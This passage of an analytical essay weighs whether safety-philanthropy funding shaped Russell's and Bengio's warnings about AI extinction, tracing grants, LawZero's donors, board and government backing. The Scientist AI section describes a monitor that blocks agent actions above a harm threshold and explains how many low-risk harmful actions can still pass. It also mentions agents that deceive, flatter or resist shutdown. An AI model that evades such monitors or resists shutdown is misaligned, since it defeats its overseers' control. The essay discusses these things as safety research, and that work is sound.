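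Some of the people who joined the centre later may have come to the subject because it had places to fill, which is what Cho suspected of junior academics. Russell told FLI at the launch that he hoped to find excellent doctoral students and postdocs and "start training the researchers who will take this forward". The centre's first list of investigators and collaborators also included Selman and Michael Wellman, two of the researchers from AAAI's 2009 panel who won FLI grants in 2015. Anyone who counts warnings from CHAI's members as separate from Russell's would need to check when each person became concerned.

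### The origin claim

By 19 April 2014, Russell had warned in an article with Hawking that humanity might lose control of AI and that this could be the last event in its history. It appears that no safety philanthropy had paid him or discussed paying him by then, though evidence of an earlier payment or discussion would refute this. The earliest such funding found is FLI's award, which came more than fourteen months after the article. Musk's gift to FLI became public nine months after the article.

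Those undated talks with Open Philanthropy are the main weakness. If one took place in 2013, the sentence would be false as written. But one early conversation would not show that money produced Russell's concern. The textbook passage dates from 2009, two years before Moskovitz and Tuna founded Good Ventures, and nobody has found a payment to Russell from the few safety organisations that existed then. A computer science professor also had little funding to hope for before FLI's 2015 competition, which Open Philanthropy regarded as the first of its kind. If Russell had taken up extinction in 2009 or 2013 to attract funding, he would have been relying on donors who had not yet appeared, at some risk to his standing in a sceptical field.

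His seat on CSER's board raises a smaller doubt. Tallinn, who co-founded CSER, later gave $779,000 to CHAI, and Russell may have joined the board before the 2014 article. He could therefore have had some hope of money by then, but that can't explain what he had published in 2009. The origin claim is very probably true of him. Knowing when he first talked with Open Philanthropy, which both sides could look up in old emails, would remove most of the remaining uncertainty.

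### The idea claim

Russell's case is weaker here. There was no safety field to prompt him when he asked what would happen if AI succeeded, and Good was writing decades before anyone organised one. But the 2009 textbook discusses Yudkowsky and Omohundro by name, and the Edge comment's point about self-preservation closely resembles Omohundro's earlier argument. The strict form of the idea claim, that nobody in the safety field persuaded Russell, is probably false, or at least no one should assert it.

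That matters less than it might, because Russell was well equipped to find mistakes in what he read. He had spent his career studying how machines make decisions, and the insect example and the n-variable argument show that he worked on the reasoning himself. His agreement with Yudkowsky therefore adds to the evidence, though less than if he had reached the same view without reading Yudkowsky's work. The same caution applies to people Russell has persuaded. Judea Pearl, another Turing Award winner, wrote for the cover of *Human Compatible* that the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". Pearl is an independent-minded expert who could have rejected the argument, but he did not arrive at it separately from Russell.

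### The persistence claim

Nobody can yet say what Russell would do if the funding stopped, because it hasn't. The large 2021 grant was for five years, so it should run out around the end of 2026, but FLI announced new support for IASEAI as recently as July. AAAI's *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025) lists the long-term future of AI among his current concerns, but this shows only that he still held the concern while the funding continued.

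The years before the funding are more informative. Between the summer of 2013 and the summer of 2015, Russell organised the conference panel, spoke at Dulwich, published the article with Hawking, answered Lanier and signed the open letter, all without any known grant from a safety donor. His endowed chair would let him give such warnings again without one. He has also not always said what would most excite a worried donor. In *Human Compatible*, published three years into Open Philanthropy's support, he answered "No" to the question of whether machines were about to overtake us and thought success in AI quite unlikely within the next few years.

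So he would very probably keep the belief and go on voicing it. He might reach fewer people, though, since he had told Open Philanthropy he would not announce the centre without new money. If Coefficient Giving lets the 2021 grant lapse and nobody replaces it, CHAI will probably shrink, and what Russell publishes over the following few years will be the first direct evidence on the claim that his belief would persist without the funding. IASEAI's grants would also have to end for that evidence to be unambiguous.

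## Yoshua Bengio's 2017 grant and his change of view in 2023

Russell wrote about human extinction years before the first safety grant in his record, but Bengio accepted a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017 and didn't warn of extinction until 2023. The dates alone therefore can't establish Bengio's independence, but they don't prove the critics right either, because he told interviewers while the grant was running that he wasn't worried.

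### What he thought before the grant

The earliest evidence is a forum user's memory of a conversation. In 2017, after Open Philanthropy published the grant, the user wrote in the thread *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research* that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" at a conference three years before, and that FLI's conference that year "seems to have changed his mind". The second claim is a guess, so the comment can't establish when his view changed. The part about 2014 is believable, though, because Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) includes Bengio among the researchers who played down superintelligence, although he didn't rule out danger in the more distant future.

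By May 2015 Bengio had also signed the open letter from FLI's Puerto Rico conference, as had Hinton and LeCun, according to the blog post *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015). Researchers could sign it without fearing catastrophe. LeCun had told Popular Science that Musk's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons was exaggerated.

In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (January 2016), Knight asked Bengio whether AI might start improving itself and become hard to control. Bengio replied that machines learned very slowly, from millions of examples, and only in specialised ways. He said he used to think "artificial stupidity" would be a better name for the field. He agreed that people should discuss the consequences of AI, but he worried more about military misuse, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over.

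In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (2016), the pseudonymous V_V concluded that Bengio had joined the public sceptics. David Krueger, then a PhD student in Bengio's lab, gave a different account in a comment under the post. He had talked with Bengio about the subject several times and wrote that Bengio "has moved on this issue". Krueger wanted researchers to take the risk seriously, so he may have overestimated the change. But he knew Bengio, and he apparently wrote the comment in 2016, when there was no grant to defend.

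The best evidence from this period is an interview Bengio gave at FLI's Asilomar conference in January 2017. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, Conn (2017) suggested that Bengio had been thinking less about AI safety before the conference, and Bengio agreed. He said he hadn't really known the safety community before, and that he had found Russell's proposals inspiring. He signed the conference's 23 principles for AI, though he doubted that anyone could be "assured" of matching a machine's goals to human values. He thought one of the greatest dangers was that people would use AI irresponsibly or for personal gain.

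Bengio made one remark that supports the critics, saying the conference had been useful "in the context of doing this grant". He didn't name the grant, but if he meant Open Philanthropy's, he was already working on it about four months before the earlier of its two award dates. In that case, he took his most visible step towards safety research when he had the prospect of funding. Krueger's comment and the 2016 interview suggest that he was mildly interested before then. But his interest was in research and public debate, and he is not on record by then as warning that machines could kill everyone.

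### The terms of the grant

Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million over four years, with $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal and $800,000 for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. Bengio had told the funder that $400,000 a year was the most he could use productively for safety work, and it granted that amount. Someone trying to get as much money as possible from an eager donor would probably not have named a limit.

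Open Philanthropy thought the institute was already fairly well funded and could make only limited use of more money. Google had begun supporting it in 2016, and it could have managed without the safety grant. Bengio had also co-founded Element AI that year. According to *One of the fathers of AI is worried about its future* (Knight, 2018), the company built a very successful business helping big companies find commercial uses for AI. Google's support and the company both gave Bengio reasons to play down the danger.

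The grant left Bengio free to change projects. Open Philanthropy hoped his students would talk to its technical advisers and other grantees about which safety work would be most effective. Some of those advisers had reservations about his proposed research. Open Philanthropy planned to talk with him after six months and then every year, and to decide in 2020 whether to renew the grant. The published terms don't mention public statements about risk.

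Open Philanthropy had picked Russell for his focus on the dangers, but it emphasised Bengio's laboratory, where many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time before moving to other universities or companies. It expected him to become a valuable member of the safety research community and to encourage his lab to take part. A critic can fairly call this recruitment, because the funder was paying a famous researcher who was new to the subject to work on it in regular contact with people who took the danger seriously, and people often come to agree with their colleagues.

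### Calm while the money lasted

The grant had little visible effect at first on Bengio's opinion of the danger. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews, Ford asked him about Musk's and Hawking's warnings of an existential threat from self-improving AI. "I'm not concerned about these things," Bengio answered. He thought it was fine for some people to study the question, but he called such scenarios science fiction and said they didn't fit the way researchers built AI. He also thought the fears might be distracting from killer robots, political advertising and biased data. The interview mentions the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in March 2018, so he had held the grant for at least eight months.

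Given that answer, the "significant overlap" Open Philanthropy had seen between his views and its own seems to have been more about which technical problems deserved work than about the risk of extinction.

The following March, Bilefsky (2019) profiled him for the New York Times in *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About 'Killer Robots'*. In the text that Gulf News reprinted, Bengio called the "Terminator scenario" ridiculous because machines have no egos or human feelings and don't long to be free. This is weaker evidence of his opinion than Ford's interview, since a person can dismiss vengeful robots and still fear a machine that pursues the wrong goal. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked him about the quotation in April 2026. Bengio thought he had meant the film's plot, but admitted that in those years he was also "hiding behind the belief" that any real danger was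 far in the future.

In a January 2019 interview with Nature, summarised in Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019), Bengio warned about lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance by authoritarian governments. He was willing to alarm the public, but about different dangers from the one his funder cared most about.

### Later grants to Mila

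Safety donors kept funding the institute, by then called Mila. Open Philanthropy's *Mila* and Good Ventures' *Université de Montréal* date the two grants for the AI consciousness project to 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Mila* gives dates for the later awards. Vipul Naik's public database of donations also lists a small award from the Effective Altruism Grants programme for machine learning research at the institute.

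| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May or July 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Mila, for Bengio, Pineau and Precup | $2,400,000 | Technical research on risks from advanced AI |
| 2017 | Effective Altruism Grants | Mila | $7,650 | Initial machine learning research |
| September 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Université de Montréal | $210,552 | AI consciousness and moral status |
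| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Mila | $237,931 | The same project |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Mila | $50,000 | Workshop on human-level AI, led by Jacob Steinhardt |
| May 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Mila | $2,000,000 | AI safety research, over two years |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | Mila | $4,000,000 | Safe AI for Humanity programme |
| 2024 | FLI and Blake Borgeson | Mila | $29,000 | Award in a round on safeguards built into AI chips |

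Only the largest 2017 grant names Bengio. About $6.1 million of the $8.9 million in the table, or 68 percent, arrived after he signed the pause letter in March 2023. His warnings can't be a result of that money unless he expected it. They may have helped attract it, as they surely helped LawZero find donors in 2025.

The table also lists no new money for work on catastrophic risk at Mila between the end of the 2017 grant and May 2023. The four-year grant would have run until 2021, although Open Philanthropy wrote that it concluded in 2020.

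### The winter of 2022 to 2023

In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio explained why he had changed his mind. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had surprised and impressed him. He then saw clear progress in GPT-4 in what he calls system 2 abilities, meaning deliberate reasoning rather than quick intuition. He thought its developers had probably kept the basic design much the same and used more computing power and more or better training.

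Bengio took this seriously in part because he had spent more than two years working on a method of training large neural networks that might supply the reasoning they still lacked. Since existing methods had already come so far, and his might close the remaining gap, he concluded that human-level AI was much nearer than he had thought. His estimate fell from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He signed the pause letter, read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He told TIME that he had felt as if he had acted well all his life and then learned he had been building a bomb.

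The public record alone can't confirm that he changed his mind that winter. His last dated dismissal here is from March 2019, and the first statement that clearly meets the threshold is the extinction statement of May 2023. His concern could have begun at any time in those four years, and only his own account narrows the interval. That account deserves considerable weight. He published it about six months after the events, apparently before Brownell asked him about effective altruists' influence, and colleagues could check what he was working on at the time. It is also unflattering, since he wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the harm his research might do. But he didn't mention the 2017 grant, which readers of an essay about his change of mind would have wanted to know about.

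Bengio's later accounts of his change of view give more weight to his family, though his 2023 essay also mentions his grandchild. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had known some of the safety arguments from books and conversations but didn't take them seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild.

When Bengio told Wiblin "It's not money" in the 2026 podcast, he was explaining why he had ignored the risk for so long. He blamed the wish to feel good about his work. He was not denying that grants influenced his warnings, and neither side should quote him as if he were.

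### Russell's book and a worried student

Bengio read and evaluated Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that the book made him more aware of a possible existential risk, but that he still thought AI research was on a good course and the danger would matter only in a distant future. Brownell's report that Bengio called the book a turning point suggests a larger effect than the essay does.

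In autumn 2023, Bengio explained his change of view to the journalist Garrison Lovely for Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. Five or ten years earlier, he might have said that people would simply build machines to do what they wanted. He began to see from Russell's book that this was hard. Then his forecast changed, and he put two points together, as in "one plus one equals two": nobody knew how to make AI safe, and it might arrive within a few years.

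Open Philanthropy had paid for the launch of Russell's centre three years before the book came out, so a safety donor's money was indirectly linked to what Bengio read. The money may have given Russell more time and helped him develop his ideas, but it wasn't the source of his argument, the core of which he had published in 2014. The $17,000 that Open Philanthropy spent on publicity for the book can't have influenced Bengio, because he saw the text before publication. The Asilomar conference is a more direct link. FLI, which also depended on safety donors, brought Bengio together there with Russell and a community he barely knew.

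Krueger came to Bengio earlier, without any known help from donors. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he discovered deep learning through Hinton's online lectures in 2012. He already feared that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction when he went to study under Bengio, and he hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry. He found that almost nobody was thinking about the risk. Bengio, who supervised his master's degree, told Lovely that he hadn't paid much attention to Krueger's concerns.

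According to a reply in the 2017 forum thread, Krueger ran safety meetups at the institute and played a significant role in getting Bengio interested. The reply alone would be weak evidence, but Bengio named Krueger to both Lovely and Wiblin when describing how he came across these ideas, and thanked him in the 2023 essay. Krueger also says that he initiated the extinction statement, which Bengio was among the first to sign. By then Krueger had his own ties to safety donors, including Tallinn's grant to his research group. Mila now lists him as a member of both Russell's centre and CSER.

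### Which explanation fits

Bengio dismissed the danger in 2018 and changed his view more than five years after the award, when the grant had probably ended. If the grant had helped to cause the change, he should have become more worried as the payments and yearly conversations accumulated. The critics' best case is that the money had a delayed effect, which nobody can rule out. Students who used it to work on safety, or advisers who visited Montreal, may have made him more familiar with the arguments and therefore readier to accept them when ChatGPT appeared.

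Open Philanthropy planned to publish notes of its conversations with Bengio if the conversations warranted it. Notes from 2018 to 2020 would help show whether his private views were changing while his public views stayed the same. Pineau and Precup shared the grant, so their later views are another comparison, although two people are too few to show much.

Bengio's connections explain the grant well. Krueger had been talking to him for years, the conference introduced him to the safety community, and Open Philanthropy met him and several of his students while it was looking for machine learning researchers to support. These connections also explain where he got his arguments about control. But they don't explain why he changed his mind when he did, since he told Lovely that he had first encountered the idea of existential risk about a decade earlier.

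The remaining possibility is that Bengio already had a mild interest in safety when he received the grant, and that the new AI systems caused his alarm. By the end of 2019, he had held the grant for more than two years, known Krueger for longer and read Russell's book, but by his own account he still felt good about his work. Then AI systems improved much faster than he had expected, and within about six months of ChatGPT's release he signed a statement about extinction.

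Hinton changed his view in the same months without a grant of this kind, and Bengio told TIME that the two had reached similar conclusions "without talking to each other". ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation, because LeCun saw the same systems and stayed unconvinced of the danger. Bengio's own research on reasoning made the forecast vivid to him, and he had learned from years of conversations and reading why a short forecast would be frightening. Most likely, people in the safety field supplied much of the argument, the technology made it urgent, and the 2017 grant contributed little or nothing.

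### The three claims

The origin claim has to be worded differently for Bengio than for Russell: "Money from safety philanthropy, received or expected, did not lead him to conclude by May 2023 that AI could cause human extinction." This is probably true, but less certain than the claim about Russell, because it depends on Bengio's own account and on the fact that the 2017 grant did not alarm him earlier. The possibility that he expected money doesn't weaken the claim much, because at Coefficient Giving's usual pace, talks about the $2 million grant of May 2024 would have begun around the end of 2023, after he had reached that conclusion. Letters from the winter of 2022–23 in which he or Mila discussed major new funding would be a reason to reconsider.

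A lower threshold makes the answer less favourable to him. He became willing to do safety research himself, rather than only approve of it, around the time of the Asilomar conference. He was apparently already preparing a grant then, so money may well have contributed to his willingness.

Bengio did not come to the idea independently. He credits Russell, Krueger and the safety literature, and there is no reason to doubt him. But he also told Wiblin that he had hoped somebody could reassure him, and that he went to people who thought everything would be fine and still found their arguments unconvincing. So his agreement adds some evidence to Russell's view. It adds the least on how hard AI is to control, which he learned about partly from Russell, and the most on how soon the danger might arrive, where he relied on his own expertise.

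By the time Bengio and Hinton signed the extinction statement, they had probably also begun to share arguments as well as conclusions. In his essay, Bengio credits Hinton's May 2023 talk in Cambridge for the argument that machines with human-level intelligence would quickly surpass people, partly because they can share knowledge so fast. Human speech carries about 39 bits a second, and computers can exchange many orders of magnitude more.

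Unlike Russell, Bengio had a grant that ended, which helps show whether his views depend on donors. The evidence is limited because he wasn't warning of extinction while the grant lasted, so he had no warnings to abandon when it ended. But he began to warn when Mila had no known grant for research on catastrophic risk, even though this meant doubting the value of his life's work. He was also a tenured professor, and he agreed with Wiblin in the full 80,000 Hours interview that changing direction is easier for people who are already established. He would very probably keep his belief and go on voicing it without donors. However, he has more to lose if they leave than he did in 2023, because he has since moved his research to AI safety and launched a nonprofit that they largely fund.

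## The donors behind LawZero

Bengio's research now depends on LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in June 2025, two years after he signed the extinction statement. Private donors paid for its first year. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to about six times those donors' known contributions.

### The first $35 million

Bengio began working on what became LawZero in the spring of 2024, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). The project grew inside Mila. It became a separate corporation in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Its name alludes to the Zeroth Law of Robotics, a science fiction rule that puts protecting humanity above everything else.

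News reports of the launch named donors but did not give the amount from each. In *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab*, Zeff (2025) put the total at $30 million and listed Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, Open Philanthropy and FLI, "among others". LawZero then had 15 staff, and SiliconANGLE reported that Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, which would have been until the end of 2026.

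On 25 August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms, and said it had now raised more than $35 million. Hemmadi (2025) noted in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero did not disclose the size of the grant. The total had risen by roughly $5 million since June, so the grant was probably about that size, or smaller if another donor also gave money over the summer.

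In January 2026 LawZero named five backers: the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, FLI and "Jaan Tallinn/Silicon Valley Community Foundation". It wrote "including" before the names, so there may be others.

More exact figures would have to come from the donors' records. The Gates Foundation's tax filing should show its grant, but the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's filing wouldn't name LawZero if the foundation sent the money directly to LawZero in Montreal.

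Some of the money may also predate the launch. Tallinn's $4 million grant to Mila in 2024 was for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) uses the same phrase, in quotation marks, for the aim of the governments' funding. The date and wording suggest, but don't prove, that Tallinn was funding LawZero's early work when it was still part of Mila. If the $30 million announced at the launch includes that grant, adding the two figures would count $4 million twice.

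### How the donors overlap

Two of LawZero's five backers, Tallinn and FLI, probably hold much the same view of AI risk, because Tallinn co-founded FLI. If Tallinn had thought Bengio's project a bad idea, FLI would probably have been less likely to fund it too, so the five backers probably didn't make five separate decisions that it deserved support.

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation most likely paid out a gift that Tallinn recommended, so it shouldn't count as a separate backer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives much of his money, keeps a donor-advised fund at the foundation, and LawZero lists him and the foundation in a single entry. Patriquin names the foundation as a backer but doesn't mention Tallinn, so a reader who combined his article with the launch coverage could easily count the same gift twice.

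FLI shares Tallinn's outlook, but most of its money has come from other donors. By July 2022 it had received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile by a conservative watchdog, puts Vitalik Buterin's donation at $665.8 million, more than a thousand times as much. Tallinn could therefore stop giving without much harming FLI's ability to support LawZero.

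Coefficient Giving has weaker ties to FLI and Tallinn. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it gave FLI general support every year from 2017 to 2020. The grants listed on its website ranged from $100,000 to $250,000 and totaled $626,000, too little to have given it much influence over FLI after Buterin's gift. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Moskovitz, also shares the cost of many awards with Tallinn in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Donors who use the same assessors and read the same research will often agree about whom to fund, even when each decides independently.

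Schmidt Sciences and the Gates Foundation are less closely connected to this group, so the five donors made perhaps three or four separate judgements. Each judgement was about whether to fund Bengio's technical project, which a donor could support without thinking extinction likely. The Gates Foundation is the clearest example. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, has said the foundation will use AI to help reduce poverty and improve health, and LawZero discussed scientific research and drug discovery as well as safety when it announced the grant.

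### Scientist AI

LawZero's project is a system called Scientist AI. Most AI companies are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions, and they start from models that imitate what people write. LawZero wants a system that explains data and makes predictions but has no goals, and Hemmadi adds that it would have no memory either. LawZero would train it on statements marked as true or false, such as "humans breathe oxygen" or "the earth is flat". When asked a question, it would give the probability that an answer is correct. LawZero hopes that such a system would have no reason to flatter or deceive its users, or to resist being switched off. It could then act as a guardrail for other companies' agents by estimating the chance that an agent's next action would do harm and blocking the action if that chance was above a set limit.

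Suppose a company sets the limit at 1 percent. If an agent proposes to delete a set of security logs and Scientist AI estimates a 3 percent chance of harm, the action doesn't go ahead. The limit is hard to choose. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each has a 0.5 percent chance of doing harm, they all pass, and the company should expect about 50 harmful actions a day. A much lower limit would stop more of those, but it would also stop a lot of useful work. The estimates would also have to be accurate for very small probabilities.

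Bengio's donors are therefore paying for a remedy. That gives LawZero an interest in people believing both that advanced AI is dangerous and that LawZero's approach can make it safer. A researcher who thought catastrophe was certain would be a poor candidate for this money. Bengio has grown more optimistic since the launch, which is consistent with an interest in promoting LawZero's approach, but one would expect the same of a researcher whose work was going well.

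### Canada and Germany

The public money took a long time to arrive. On 19 February 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that the federal government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). LawZero couldn't yet say how much it was asking for. In July its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that he was seeking federal help with growth and computing costs. Whenever Bengio spoke in public between February and September, his organisation was hoping for a large sum from Ottawa.

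The two governments announced the funding on 16 September at a conference in Montreal. BetaKit wrote that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) described the funding in its announcement's headline as a commitment of "up to" that amount. Germany is to pay half, or €100 million according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. That leaves up to C$150 million for Canada.

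The German money is for research and development at a new LawZero site in Germany, and LawZero plans an office in Berlin. The funding will also pay for more scientists and for large-scale computing. According to Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, part of the computing infrastructure will be in Canada, where LawZero will work with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. Neither Fortin nor the AFP report gives a payment period or the conditions LawZero must meet to receive the full amount.

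Headlines made the gap between the governments' commitment and the private gifts look larger than it is, because the $300 million commitment is in Canadian dollars and the $35 million in gifts is in American dollars. If an American dollar is worth C$1.40, the governments' maximum is about US$214 million.

| Situation | Philanthropy | Governments | Philanthropic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Gates grant, August 2025 | US$35 million | None | 100% |
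| Governments pay the full amount | US$35 million | US$214 million | 14% |
| Governments pay half of it | US$35 million | US$107 million | 25% |
| Governments pay it all and philanthropy has doubled | US$70 million | US$214 million | 25% |

The exchange rate barely affects the share in the second row, which stays at 13 or 14 percent at any rate between C$1.30 and C$1.45 to the US dollar. The age of the $35 million figure matters more, because it dates from August 2025 and LawZero has been raising money since. Still, the governments would overtake a philanthropic total of $35 million once they had paid about C$49 million, a sixth of the maximum.

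The charge that safety donors fund Bengio's laboratory was accurate in 2025, but those donors may soon provide only a small part of its budget. If the governments pay in full, LawZero could lose every private donor it has named and still have far more money than it started with.

However, the governments' decision is poor evidence that the danger is real. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, described the project as an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents", which is Bengio's argument. If ministers believe it because Bengio told them, their funding is not additional evidence for it. The governments also had reasons to invest that were unrelated to catastrophe. Solomon said the investment would strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity", and AFP reported the announcement in the context of Canada's and the European Union's search for allies while American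 trade and foreign policy is unpredictable.

### The board and the aim of insulation

LawZero has said that it chose to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures", which it thinks could compromise safety. Sixteen months after its incorporation, two governments had become its largest prospective funders.

The people responsible for protecting its mission took up their posts earlier that year. On 15 January, LawZero (2026) announced a board of six:

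- Maria Eitel, the chair, who founded the Nike Foundation
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former California Supreme Court justice
- Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*
- Valérie Pisano, chief executive of Mila
- John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce
- Bengio himself

Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, became the first member of a separate advisory council. LawZero used a recruitment firm to help with the appointments.

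The directors' published biographies mention no post at any of the five named donors, which offers some protection against a donor who wants to steer the research. Eitel, Cuéllar and Rose have all built careers elsewhere. Pisano is less detached, because Mila, LawZero's operating partner, received $6 million from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy in 2024 alone. Bengio sits on the board that oversees his own work as scientific director. LawZero's announcement doesn't explain how directors are chosen or removed, so it is hard to tell what would happen if the others disagreed with him.

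LawZero listed fundraising and computing strategy among the priorities of its board and council for the year, along with safeguarding the mission. This is normal for a nonprofit, but it means the people who would have to refuse a grant with bad conditions are also expected to bring grants in.

The pressure that public money puts on LawZero will depend on terms that do not appear in the coverage of Canada and Germany's announcement. If the two governments pay most of the money early, they will have little left to withhold. If they pay it year by year, subject to a minister's approval, LawZero could lose a large part of its income after a change of government or an unwelcome speech. Having two governments as donors helps a little, because LawZero would still have one's half if it quarrelled with the other. But if both paid the full amount, each would supply about 43 percent of all the money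 LawZero is known to have raised, and few organisations could lose that much without dismissing staff.

A government also may not want what a safety donor wants. Solomon said the investment would ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms", and he has spoken of LawZero together with Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models. A government trying to build a national AI industry might welcome warnings about American laboratories but be less pleased by a call to regulate Canadian ones. This money could therefore push Bengio to say less about some dangers, whereas critics of safety philanthropy accuse it of encouraging people to say more. If Bengio criticised Canadian or German AI policy in public while payments were still due, that would be a useful sign that he was insulated from this pressure.

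LawZero also still faces market pressure. It hopes to make products from Scientist AI, and Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that it might work with companies such as Cohere to build its method into their models. Patriquin cites a forecast that the market for AI trust, risk and security products will reach US$21 billion by 2035. A business that sells guardrails does better when customers are worried. Ramadori answered that if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, "we'll still be opening champagne bottles". He may well mean it, but nobody can test the promise until LawZero has a product and a payroll that depends on selling it. LawZero had about 40 staff in July, and Ramadori could see it reaching 100 within a year and eventually well over 300.

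### LawZero's money and Bengio's own

A $30 million gift to LawZero pays for salaries and computers, and Bengio, as director of a nonprofit, can't take what is left over as an owner could. He also remains a full professor at the Université de Montréal. LawZero's announcement of the board doesn't mention whether LawZero also pays him, and a critic who says that donors made him rich would need evidence.

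Bengio's known commercial interests gave him reason to promote AI rather than warn about it. ServiceNow, an American software company, bought Element AI, which he had co-founded, for $230 million in 2020. The price doesn't show how much Bengio received, but any personal gain came from the ordinary business of selling AI, about three years before he warned that the technology could kill everyone.

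Through LawZero, donors give Bengio a large team working on his own idea, and an announcement by ministers from two countries adds to his standing. Under the National Academies' definition, these benefits give him a conflict of interest whenever he speaks about how dangerous AI agents are or how well his alternative might work, even if LawZero pays him nothing.

### What the gifts show about 2023

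These gifts could have caused Bengio's change of view in 2023 only if he had foreseen them. According to Patriquin, he first tried to persuade the public and the AI companies, and started on what became LawZero in the spring of 2024, after seeing that development continued anyway. If he had been planning a laboratory funded by safety donors when he wrote his first warnings, there should be emails or budgets from early 2023 that show it, but none have come to light.

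The gifts don't prove that Bengio was independent either. Two of LawZero's first donors already had a connection with him when he changed his mind, Open Philanthropy through the 2017 grant and FLI through the Asilomar conference. We can't tell from their 2025 gifts whether those earlier contacts influenced him.

The gifts show that donors wanted to support Bengio once he was worried and had a plan. In 2025, a Turing Award winner who warned of catastrophe and proposed a technical answer would have attracted safety donors whether his motive was alarm at ChatGPT or the hope of a grant. LawZero's donor list is therefore useful for judging what Bengio says about Scientist AI today, but it is almost no help in finding out why he signed the extinction statement.

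## Senior researchers who warned without this money

Bengio and Russell have both accepted money from safety philanthropy, so their histories can't fully show whether scientists of their standing would have the same worry without it. The natural comparison is with people who gave the same warning but took none of the money. If there are several, donors can't be the only source of the concern, though donors may still have influenced Bengio or Russell.

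### Who belongs in the comparison

Anyone could fill such a group with convenient names, so the rules have to come first. A researcher belongs in it if:

- they had an established record in AI or computing when they spoke
- they made a dated public statement that machines could escape human control or wipe out humanity
- no earlier grant to them or their laboratory appears in the records of Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, FLI or the Survival and Flourishing Fund

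A researcher who accepts a grant leaves the group on that date, but their earlier statements still count as warnings made without the money. A grant to a researcher's employer counts as money to the researcher if it paid for the employer's AI work in general, but not if it went to an unrelated group at a large university. Finding no grant is weak evidence that nobody paid the researcher, because fees and flights seldom appear in public records.

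The rule about employers excludes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Hinton, who once taught Sutskever, described him as "quite concerned" in a May 2023 interview (Lazarus 2023, *The godfather of AI*). Grant records also can't establish that DeepMind's three founders worked without this money, because start-ups raise money from investors, and a safety donor could be one of them.

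### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, raised the subject in two texts from about 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he said that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". In the other text, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and thought that humans would feel greatly humbled even so. He meets the threshold for loss of control, but he describes harm to human pride, and neither passage predicts that anyone would die.

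Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came much closer to the argument Russell makes today. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of training, could beat the man who had programmed it.

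Wiener thought a machine could be dangerous just by being faster than people, even if it was no cleverer, because the damage might be done before its operators understood what it was doing. They therefore had to be sure at the start that they had given it "the purpose which we really desire". A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games to decide when to launch missiles could win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

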